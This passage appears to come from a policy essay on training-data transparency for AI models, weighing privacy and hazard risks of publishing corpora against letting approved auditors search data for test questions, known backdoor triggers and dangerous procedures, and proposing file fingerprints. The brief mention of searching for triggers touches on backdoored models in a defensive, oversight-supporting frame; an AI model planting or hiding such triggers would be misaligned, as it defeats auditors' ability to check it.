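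Privacy is a stronger argument against publishing whole corpora. A search engine that finds test questions in a corpus can also find someone's home address in milliseconds, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can expose personal, copyrighted and toxic text. The original pages may already be public, but a searchable copy makes them easier to find and can remain after they are deleted.

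Disclosure can also point people to hazardous material. A list of the pages that a safety filter removed would show someone who wants to build a weapon what to read. Publishing only the finished corpus is safer, because ordinary filters remove far more pages than a safety filter does, which makes the dangerous ones hard to pick out among the billions of missing pages.

Companies could avoid much of this harm by letting approved auditors search the data without copying it. The independent evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to accept could search for test questions, known triggers and dangerous procedures, and receive counts of matches or short extracts. At infini-gram's seven bytes per token, an index of 36 trillion tokens would take up about 250 terabytes, which is very little storage for a company that trains such models.

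Auditors would still need to know that they were searching the right data. A company could publish a fingerprint of each data file before training, so that auditors could detect any later changes. This would not prove that the company trained only on those files, and auditors could not tell from the files why the company chose them. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasons behind their datasets stay hidden. Auditors would therefore also need the filtering code, the instructions for the people and models that rated documents, and the results of tests comparing different versions of the data.
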